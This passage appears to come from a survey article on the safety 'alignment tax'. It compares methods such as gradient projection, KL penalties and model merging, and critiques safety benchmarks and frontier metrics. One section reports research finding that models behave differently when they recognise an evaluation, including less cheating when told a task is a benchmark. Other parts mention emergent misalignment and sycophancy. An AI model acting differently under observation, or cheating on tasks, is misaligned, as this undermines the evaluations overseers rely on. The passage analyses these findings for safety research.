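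The table gives results for SFT followed by DPO on safety data whose preferred responses are refusals. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests from real conversations, SimpleQA measures accuracy on short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | Average gain (%) |
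|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 | – |
| Safety training alone | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 | 33.98 |
| with general data | 73.16 | 35.20 | 3.49 | 70.86 | 56.93 | 18.99 |
| with merging | 73.44 | 50.00 | 1.62 | 72.93 | 60.44 | 23.86 |
| with OGPSA | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 | 42.74 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 | – |
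| Safety training alone | 99.87 | 59.40 | 0.28 | 69.00 | 43.25 | 19.74 |
| with general data | 75.73 | 17.60 | 4.05 | 66.71 | 59.15 | 16.82 |
| with merging | 83.29 | 36.00 | 1.04 | 70.21 | 62.11 | 11.72 |
| with OGPSA | 94.48 | 45.80 | 3.28 | 70.00 | 57.67 | 32.98 |

The average gain is the mean percentage change from the original model over ten tests, including five that the table omits. Tests with low starting scores can therefore affect it heavily. On Qwen, OGPSA raised SimpleQA from 0.53 to 3.03, only 2.5 percentage points, but this accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8-point rise in the average gain. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole rise, since the average gain over the other nine tests is lower with OGPSA (about 28.6%) than without it (about 31.4%).

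WildChat also starts low, but it distorts the average in the other direction. If we leave out both tests, OGPSA leads on Llama by about 8.4% to 0.8%, and on Qwen by 17.4% to 14.1%. So the advantage doesn't depend on SimpleQA alone, but its size depends heavily on which tests we count. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

OGPSA reduced the alignment tax but did not remove it, and it did not dominate plain safety training on either model. On Qwen, it recovered almost all of the lost instruction-following ability, but MMLU was 1.5 points lower than with safety training alone. On Llama, it raised IFEval by 14 points, but WildChat refusals fell by 14 points.

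Data mixing and merging had only one setting each. The mix added 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples. Merging averaged the parameters of the original model and the safety-trained one. On Llama, the merged model was less safe than the OGPSA model but had higher MMLU and IFEval scores, so which is better again depends on what the developer wants. Weighting the two models differently in the average would have given a different tradeoff between safety and capability. Since merging happens after training, trying a range of weights would have required only more testing.

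### How much do the reference data and the refreshes matter?

Sun and colleagues' smaller experiments on Qwen test two of the gaps in the Taylor argument. When they trained with DPO and never refreshed the reference gradients, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, about the same as without projection (1.57). Refreshing every ten steps raised it to 2.91, every five steps to 3.35, and every two steps to 3.49. This fits the prediction that a fixed projection goes stale. But IFEval was lower with a refresh every two steps (59.89) than with one every five (63.40).

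The choice of reference data also mattered, but a developer can't assume that protection follows the data's subject matter. SimpleQA was 1.94 with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17 with only the truthfulness gradient. In an SFT experiment, however, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K raised SimpleQA from 0.79 to 3.44, almost as much as the truthfulness examples did.

OGPSA also requires more compute than plain SFT. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

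### When alignment is what needs protecting

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that comes closer to testing whole curves. It reverses the roles of the two objectives, training a model on a new task while trying to preserve its existing alignment. The projection is mathematically the same, with the gradient of an alignment loss in place of g.

They compared seven methods:

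- mixing alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the alignment examples
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations of those examples
- gradient projection
- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto a "safety-aligned" subspace
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment data in separate low-rank subspaces

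Their first experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give harmful advice only on medical questions. This goal is artificial, but it clearly tests whether a method can confine what a model learns. They gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to preserve alignment elsewhere.

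The KL penalty and DPO gave the best tradeoff curves, ahead of gradient projection and the other more elaborate methods. Simply mixing in the alignment examples did not help, and weighting them more heavily helped only when the weight was high enough to reduce performance on the task. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the small alignment set of 300 examples. They also found that a more diverse set worked better, so the failure may be due more to the original set than to mixing.

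Unlike the usual KL penalty in RLHF, this one compares the trained and original models only on the alignment prompts, so it doesn't penalize changes in the model's answers to the medical prompts. It also constrains the model's whole probability distribution on the alignment prompts, whereas gradient projection constrains only the slope of one average loss.

The second experiment used a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. The training data included problems about greatest common divisors. In some of them, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers that it could otherwise have corrected. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

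Gradient projection had the best combination of scores in this experiment, and the KL penalty was only promising. But the 95% confidence intervals, from six training runs per method, were wide, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The evidence for the KL penalty is firmer in the medical experiment, where results varied little between runs.

Gradient projection appears in these plots as a single point because, according to Azarbal and colleagues, it has no obvious setting to vary. One simple option is to remove only a fraction κ of the component along g, so that κ = 0 is ordinary training and κ = 1 is full projection. In the two-gradient example, κ = 0.5 gives the direction (−0.5, 1), which lowers the safety loss at a rate of 1.5 and raises the capability loss at a rate of 1. By varying κ, a developer could plot a curve for projection and compare it with the others.

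### How good is a tuned KL penalty?

A KL penalty can be a strong baseline and still fail badly on some tasks. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested several defenses and tuned the strength of each. Without a defense, training Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal advice made 25.3% of its answers to general questions misaligned. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 cut this to 2.2%.

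They then tested whether the penalty stopped the model from learning harmless tasks. In one task, arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while training with the KL penalty never exceeded 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. These are single runs, but the arithmetic gap is too large to be noise.

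The choice of data for the penalty may explain part of this failure. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the same data the model was learning from, so it directly opposed learning the symbols' new meanings. Azarbal and colleagues' penalty, which applies only to alignment prompts, would avoid this conflict. The equivalent for safety training would be to penalize changes in the model's answers to general prompts but not to harmful ones.

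Mixing in selected data can also work much better than a random half-and-half mix. Kaczér and colleagues ranked candidate examples by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted the answers than an aligned model did. They removed refusals and added the top-ranked examples, in an amount equal to 5% of the training data. This reduced emergent misalignment by about 94% on average and didn't stop the model from learning the arithmetic task.

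### What a fair test would vary

A fair test of projection would sweep the settings of every method compared. The KL penalty's coefficient would range from perhaps 0.001 to 1, with the penalty applied to safety prompts in some runs and to general prompts in others. Data mixing runs would vary the proportion of general data and its source, including answers written by the original model. Merging runs would vary each model's share of the average. Projection runs would vary NSPO's threshold and OGPSA's fraction κ.

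All methods would need the same general examples and an equally careful search over learning rates and training lengths. Otherwise, projection could score better because it used better data or because its steps happened to be a better size. Running each setting several times would show whether the gaps between curves exceeded the noise.

The capability tests should include skills absent from the reference data, such as translation if the data contain only mathematics and code. If projection kept more capability than a tuned KL penalty at the same level of safety, including on these skills, a developer would have good reason to prefer it.

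## Do the training losses stand for safety and capability?

The guarantees for projection and gradient surgery concern losses on a particular set of training examples, but a developer wants to know how the model will behave in use. Losses on new data and benchmark scores are intermediate stages between the two. A model can do well at one stage and badly at the next, so a stationarity theorem supports a claim about behavior only if the results at each stage carry over to the next.

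### From the training sample to new data

Suppose a developer trains the two-weight model on an unrepresentative sample. The losses over all possible data are (a − 1)² + (b − 0.1)² and (a + 1)² + (b − 0.1)². A run that ends at a = 0, b = 0 has a stationarity gap of zero on the sample. Over all possible data the gap is 0.2, and moving to b = 0.1 would lower both losses.

*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) splits the gap on new data into the gap on the training sample plus the difference between the two gaps. It bounds both parts for MoDo, a minibatch version of MGDA that adjusts its loss weights a little at each step, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 0, MoDo trains on a fixed weighted sum of the losses, and with a large γ it behaves like MGDA.

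Longer training shrinks the gap on the sample, but for nonconvex losses, the bound on the difference between that gap and the gap on new data grows like √(T/n), where T is the number of training steps and n is the number of training examples. With the best balance between these two effects, the bound on the new-data gap shrinks like 1/n^(1/6). If MoDo is also required to converge to MGDA's conflict-avoiding direction, the rate worsens to 1/n^(1/10). Halving the bound then takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 64 times.

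The rate worsens because the loss weights have to change faster than the model's parameters to track the conflict-avoiding direction. This adds an error of order √γ to the bound on the sample gap. MoDo needs more steps to reduce that error, and the extra steps fit the model more closely to its sample.

For strongly convex losses, weights that depend on the sample cause another problem. Replacing one training example changes the gradients, which changes the weights and then every later step. Two runs on nearly identical datasets may therefore head for different points on the frontier, whereas with fixed weights they would head for nearly the same minimum. The bound shrinks like 1/√n when the weights barely move, but only like 1/n^(1/6) when they follow the conflict-avoiding direction.

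These are upper bounds, so a worse bound does not prove that the model is worse. But when Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, raising γ brought the steps closer to the conflict-avoiding direction and increased the gap on both training and test data. The three losses scored the same predictions in different ways, so they probably conflicted less than safety and capability losses would. The English-to-Romanian models that overfitted under gradient surgery are a more realistic case. Conflict avoidance can also help. In a toy problem, MGDA reached the sample's frontier from every starting point, while a fixed weighted sum got stuck from some.

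### From a loss to a score

If each score depended only on its own loss and always rose when that loss fell, a model that was Pareto optimal in the losses would also be Pareto optimal in the scores. This assumption can fail when losses and scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose two models each answer two questions, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to each, and the loss on each question is −log σ(m), where m is the log-odds of the right answer.

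| Model | Log-odds of the right answers | Average loss | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and −0.1 | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 2 of 2 |

If the same thing happens on both a capability test and a safety test, A dominates B in the losses but scores worse than B on both tests. Training could still end at A, with a valid proof that A is Pareto stationary or even Pareto optimal.

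Pollanen (2026) found something similar with DPO in *The Viscosity of Logic*, which reports training three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β each. Pollanen measured each trained model's preference margin, which is how strongly it favors the chosen responses over the rejected ones, and tested it on 14 short items covering logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. For Mistral-7B, β = 0.1 gave the largest margin, 8.3. The run with β = 0.008 had a margin of 7.3 but scored better in all five categories, so a developer who picked the run with the largest margin would have picked a dominated model.

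For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the preference margin and the logic score was −0.91 across the 13 runs, but for Mistral it was +0.27. There were only three logic items and LLaMA's logic score barely changed, so its negative correlation may reflect very small differences. Each β also defines a different loss, so the runs were not minimizing the same quantity. The results are a good reason not to choose between runs by their margins, but they don't show that lowering a single DPO loss generally harms reasoning.

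### Memorizing a small safety dataset

A safety dataset is meant to represent a much wider range of situations than it contains, and a model can overfit to it. This happened in the seven-method comparison by Azarbal and colleagues, where the alignment set was small.

A stationarity test would not detect this failure, which might even help a model pass. Once a model has memorized its alignment examples, the gradient of the alignment loss is almost zero. That alone makes the model almost Pareto stationary, however badly it behaves on other inputs.

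A toy experiment from the same project shows that data coverage matters. Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to assign colors to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories. They then retrained it with some colors swapped, using only words for positive emotions. Accuracy on the other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category preserved the model's answers for that word but hardly helped elsewhere. Using five words from that category also improved accuracy in categories missing from the added data.

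The subject of the alignment examples mattered too. When training on greatest common divisors made a model sycophantic, only alignment examples on that topic stopped it from confirming users' wrong answers about it. A low loss on alignment examples about another subject would have misled the developer.

### What does a safety benchmark measure?

Even on new prompts, a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the direction along which the models varied most, and computed that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. The table gives some results for chat models, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

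| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

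For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble capability tests. Such benchmarks make it easy to present a capability gain as a safety gain, which is called safetywashing. A larger model would usually score better on both TruthfulQA and general knowledge, so its developer could report an improved safety-capability frontier without having done any safety work. If the sycophancy test replaced TruthfulQA, the same model would probably seem to trade safety for capability.

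Two scores that correlate across models can still move in opposite directions when a developer changes one model. In the realignment experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA rose while the mathematics score fell. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, although its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.955. A before-and-after comparison of one model may therefore be informative even on a benchmark that is useless for ranking different models.

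Later work finds that some safety benchmarks are largely independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions as agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics and tests of what it tends to do. But a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety well, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

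*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend even on the scoring rule. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16, although both scores came from the same answers. A program that labeled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

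Changing the benchmark can also reverse the ranking of two models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | GPQA (%) | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

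Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, so it lies on the empirical frontier when that benchmark is the safety axis. When InjecAgent is used instead, 15 models dominate it, including GPT-4.1-nano. Part of Llama's AgentHarm score may reflect low capability, because the benchmark scores a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

The two benchmarks test different behaviors, so neither result is wrong, but a claim that a model is on the safety-capability frontier is incomplete without the names of the tests. *DeepSight* (2026) similarly reports that none of 14 models had the best score on more than two of its tests of severe risks.

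Apparent tradeoffs can also come from testing too few models. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and recognizing safe records on R-Judge was −0.64. With 18 models it was 0.02.

### Models that recognize a test

A benchmark score predicts a model's behavior in real use only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared behavior in the two settings for six models at OpenAI, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, though one might have expected models to behave better when they suspected a test.

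Telling the agent what the test measured changed its performance significantly, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. The gaps were also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

Other results suggest that safety scores are inflated. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs,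 but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed that there was a benchmark and also hinted at what it measured.

Since the bias can raise or lower a safety score, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Measuring test awareness alone doesn't show its effect either. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the report gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by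 how much.

### Average and worst-case safety

A safety loss is usually an average over prompts, so it can fall while the worst case gets much worse. For example, the loss might be the average, over 1,000 harmful requests, of the negative log of the probability that the model refuses.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing each of 999 requests | 90% | 99.9% |
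| Probability of refusing the remaining request | 90% | 1% |
| Average loss | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| Average loss on the worst ten requests | 0.105 | 0.461 |

The average loss falls by about 95%, but the model now almost always complies with one request. If that request is for help with a weapon, the model may have become more dangerous overall. Gradient surgery doesn't prevent this. MGDA protects whichever objective is improving more slowly, but each objective is an average over prompts.

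A developer could train on the worst ten requests instead, and the loss would then reflect this failure but still cover only requests in the dataset. Testing has a similar limit. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would be 3,000 failures in a million requests, and people who want harmful help don't choose their requests at random.

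Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research should put limits on the worst outcomes, and that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%. Four of the ten alignment papers in his pilot review reported worst-case or adversarial results.

Averaging over categories can hide failures too. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored six models on five kinds of safety while they worked on tasks set by students. The models were within about 10 points of one another on four of the five, but the best and worst were 53 points apart on staying inside the assigned workspace. That gap would contribute less than 11 points to the difference between two models' equally weighted averages.

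### When is a surrogate good enough?

One could object that safety shouldn't be held to a higher standard than the rest of machine learning, which always relies on surrogates. For example, accuracy has no useful gradient, so developers train image classifiers on a smooth loss instead, and the classifiers work well.

The reply is convincing when the developer can measure the real goal often enough to notice when the surrogate fails. Many capabilities meet this condition. Running a program shows whether it works, new test problems can closely resemble the ones users will bring, and one wrong answer in a thousand is often tolerable. Some safety problems meet it too, if they are mild and happen often enough to count. The reply is much weaker for rare, severe harms, because tests contain few examples of them and attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

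Even where the reply is right, it justifies only training on the surrogate. Evidence of safe behavior has to come from measuring the behavior, not from a theorem about the surrogate.

Developers can make those measurements more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which the new model replies to de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. Outside researchers rarely have such data, so OpenAI tested whether public conversations could substitute for them. It had five models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 public chats, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behavior with its best estimates of the rates in real use. This comparison works only for behavior common enough to measure, so it can't validate a surrogate for the rarest failures.

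## How should the alignment tax be measured as a frontier?

Even with good measures of safety and capability, two developers can report very different alignment taxes for the same training method, because the tax depends on how safe each makes the model. A small invented example shows how much the definition of the tax matters.

### One example, several definitions

Suppose a model without safety training scores 70.5 on a capability test and gives harmful answers to 30% of the prompts in a safety test. A developer trains it with each of two methods, A and B, at four strengths. The tax in the table is how far the capability score falls below 70.5.

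| Violations (%) | Capability with A | Capability with B | Tax of A | Tax of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 68 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 69 | 67.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 66 | 67 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a version of the usual definition, in which the safety tax on reasoning is the drop from the base model's score, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Suppose one paper introduces method A with a model that has a 10% violation rate and reports a tax of 1.5, while another introduces method B with a model that has a 2% violation rate and reports a tax of 5.5. A appears to have a much lower tax, but at a 2% violation rate its tax is nearly twice B's.

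Counting improvements as zero also biases the average tax upward. If safety training has no real effect on capability, and noise changes the score by +1 in one run and −1 in another, the two taxes are 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. Canale keeps the sign, so a capability gain counts as a negative tax.

Canale also fixes the safety target before measuring the loss. When a developer has several trained models to choose from, this gives

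tax(T) = capability of the starting model − highest capability among trained models with at most T violations

A has a lower alignment tax than B at a target of 10%, but a higher one at 5% or 2%. If we join the measured points with straight lines, the curves cross at 7%. A fixed target makes the comparison fair, but someone has to justify the target. A 10% rate of mildly rude replies might be tolerable, but a 2% rate of help with weapons would not be.

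The result is also only an upper bound on the unavoidable tax, because a third method might do better than both A and B. A developer who can use either A or B already has a lower tax than one committed to a single method: 1.5 at 10% and 5.5 at 2%.

### Expressing the loss as training compute

A three-point loss can be small on one test and large on another. Canale suggests converting the loss into an equivalent amount of training compute. To do this, the developer needs a family of models of different sizes and a curve of their capability against training compute.

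Suppose the score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. Losing x points is then equivalent to dividing compute by 10^(x/10). At 10% violations, A's tax is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.4, and B's to dividing it by 2. At 2% violations, the factors are about 11 for A and 3.5 for B. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 3 points, B's 3-point loss at 10% violations would be equivalent to a tenfold cut in compute.

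The conversion doesn't change which method loses less on a given test, but it makes losses on different tests easier to compare, unless a test is near its ceiling. The curve is almost flat there, so a noisy half-point change can correspond to a very large amount of compute. A safety-trained model may also lose one skill and keep the rest. No smaller model would then resemble it, and the converted loss would differ from test to test.

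Canale's own experiments instead measured the effort needed to reach a safety target. One reanalyzed public data on Pythia text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist adversarial attacks. Reducing the attack success rate to 10% took about 0.3% of the pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The classifiers also had to stay within two points of their original accuracy, so this study treated capability as a constraint, not as what it measured.

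None of the classifiers trained against a weaker attack reached the 10% target. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. The tax at 10% is undefined for such a method, and a report should list it as "not reached". Leaving these runs out of an average would understate the method's tax.

### What does hypervolume measure?

Papers that compare many methods often reduce each curve to its hypervolume, the size of the region that the method's models dominate. With two objectives, this is an area. The researcher chooses a worst value for each objective to keep the region finite.

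Let those values be 30% violations and a capability of 55. Method A's strictest model has 2% violations and a capability of 60, so between 2% and 5% violations it contributes a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high. The next model takes over at 5%, and so on. For A the total is

(60 − 55) × 3 + (66 − 55) × 5 + (69 − 55) × 10 + (70 − 55) × 10 = 360

A has a hypervolume of 360 and B has 345, even though A's tax at 2% violations is almost double B's. A's total is larger because 290 of its units lie between 10% and 30% violations. A developer who would never release a model with more than 10% violations would gain nothing from that region.

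Small changes in the calculation reverse the ranking. B wins by 215 to 210 if the limit is 20% violations instead of 30%. B also wins, by about 31 to 28, if we keep the 30% limit but measure violations on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the rate counts equally.

Hypervolume is still useful when one curve is better everywhere, because that curve has the larger area whatever limits the researcher chooses, provided the difference falls inside them. When the curves cross, which one has the larger area depends on the limits and the scale, so choosing these amounts to choosing a safety target without stating it. A plot of both curves, with the tax at two or three stated targets, lets readers apply their own targets.

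### Reward against forgetting

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured such curves in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. In each round they sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores for common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early could have reported a negative tax on those questions.

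They then compared ways to reduce the forgetting, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the parameters, low-rank updates, and a penalty on changes to the model's outputs. All of them preserved more capability at the price of a lower reward. The best curve nearly everywhere came from model averaging, which uses the parameters

(1 − α) × parameters before RLHF + α × parameters after RLHF

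Varying α from 0 to 1 traces a curve from a single training run. Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pretraining data during RLHF. Even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

Averaging only the lower layers of the network improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, which suggests that ordinary RLHF had ended at a dominated model. Lin and colleagues then used a different α for each group of layers, which improved the frontier further. However, their main curves come from a small model, and the reward combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so the curves show the capability lost to preference training in general more than the capability lost to safety training.

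### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. The table gives results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B, with accuracy on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

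| Model | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

By the usual definition, the tax is 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. But the DirectRefusal model is far safer, so we can't tell from these numbers which dataset would reduce reasoning less at the same level of safety, say 10% harmful answers. We can make a rough comparison at SafeChain's level, where 30.8% of answers to harmful questions are harmful. A developer could match that by randomly sending about half of all requests to the original model and the rest to the DirectRefusal model, and the average reasoning score would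 be 48. SafeChain scores higher, at 56.3, but a shorter training run on DirectRefusal might also score above 48 at that level of safety.

Huang and colleagues conclude that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They tested only one training setting per dataset, which is too little evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable, especially since the safety data included no reasoning problems that might have preserved the skill. The smaller tax, 7.1 points for the SafeChain model, is also imprecise. Nearly half of it comes from the model solving three fewer problems than the original on AIME24, which has only 30.

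Another of their results shows that the drop in capability can be misleading on its own. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a second reasoning model, LIMO-32B, from 49.49% to 41.41%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Under the usual definition, the safety tax is 8 points, even though the training did not make the model safer. On a plot of both scores, the starting model dominates the trained one.

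Unequal safety levels also complicate later work on reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a finding that shorter reasoning traces in the safety data give a better tradeoff. This seems to conflict with the large tax of DirectRefusal, whose traces are very short, but only a comparison at equal safety could show whether it does.

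### SFT and DPO curves for human values

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, plot gain against tax for SFT and DPO, but their tax measures how strongly shifts in a model's different values correlate, not any change in capability. They asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after training, and recorded how much each judgment shifted on ten values, such as security, tradition and power. A high tax means that training for one value also shifted others, whether or not those changes were good.

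The table shows the checkpoints that Chen and Shen mark as undominated within each method, for a Qwen3-4B model trained to give less weight to power.

| Method and training step | Gain on the target value | Tax | Undominated across both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | no |
| DPO, 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | yes |
| DPO, 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | yes |
| SFT, 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | yes |
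| SFT, 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | yes |

DPO's best gain is more than four times SFT's in Chen and Shen's numbers, although they write that SFT attains the higher gain. The last row is undominated only because its tax is low. Its gain is negative, so training moved the target value in the wrong direction. Setting a minimum gain in advance would exclude such points.

All the points for a method are checkpoints from one run, so they show how the tradeoff changes during training. They don't show the best the method could do at each level of gain with other settings. The tax also had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the paper's prompting experiments. If the training runs vary as much, the difference between 0.126 and 0.131 could be noise.

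### When a sweep isn't smooth

Pollanen's DPO runs at 13 values of β suggest that capability may not change gradually between settings, so a curve drawn through only a few of them could miss sharp changes. For Mistral-7B, the average score on the logic items was −0.23 at β = 0.006, +0.16 at 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009, +0.15 at 0.012 and −0.04 at 0.015. A positive score means that, on average, the model gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Pollanen interprets this pattern as a narrow, sharply bounded band of settings in which logic works.

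Some of the variation in the sweep is probably noise. Five runs at β = 0.006 with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a difference of 0.2 between two single runs could easily arise by chance. The sweep's run at β = 0.010 scored +0.04, but five runs at the same setting in a later test averaged +0.29.

Pollanen's later test of path dependence compared 200 steps at β = 0.01 with 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The average logic score was +0.29 after the first path and −0.12 after the second, although both ended at the same β. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher value did lasting damage. But the second path also had twice as many steps, so we would need a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 to tell whether the higher β or the extra training lowered the score. Either way, the final value of β does not determine the model's operating point, so a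 fair sweep starts every run from the same checkpoint and reports the whole training schedule.

Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger alignment pressure, whereas a larger β is usually interpreted as keeping the model closer to the reference. A frontier plot avoids this disagreement because its axes are measured safety and capability, and β only labels the points.

### Do AI laboratories publish safety-helpfulness curves?

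Some laboratories publish controlled comparisons or plots that come close to measuring a frontier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two kinds of safety training at OpenAI. OpenAI trained one version of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to give "safe completions", helping as much as the safety policy allows, for instance with general information but no operational details. Both versions had the same architecture, the same other training data and the same amount of safety training.

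They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. It was also more helpful. The gap was more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, where it offered alternatives instead of only refusing. This is much stronger evidence than the paper's second comparison, between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in architecture, data and general ability.

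Each kind of training still has only one operating point. Safe-completion training used the reward h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The developer could trace a curve by changing the reward to h × s^k and training with different values of k. A completely safe answer with h = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 for any k. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gets a higher reward than that when k = 1 (0.54) but a lower one when k = 2 (0.32).

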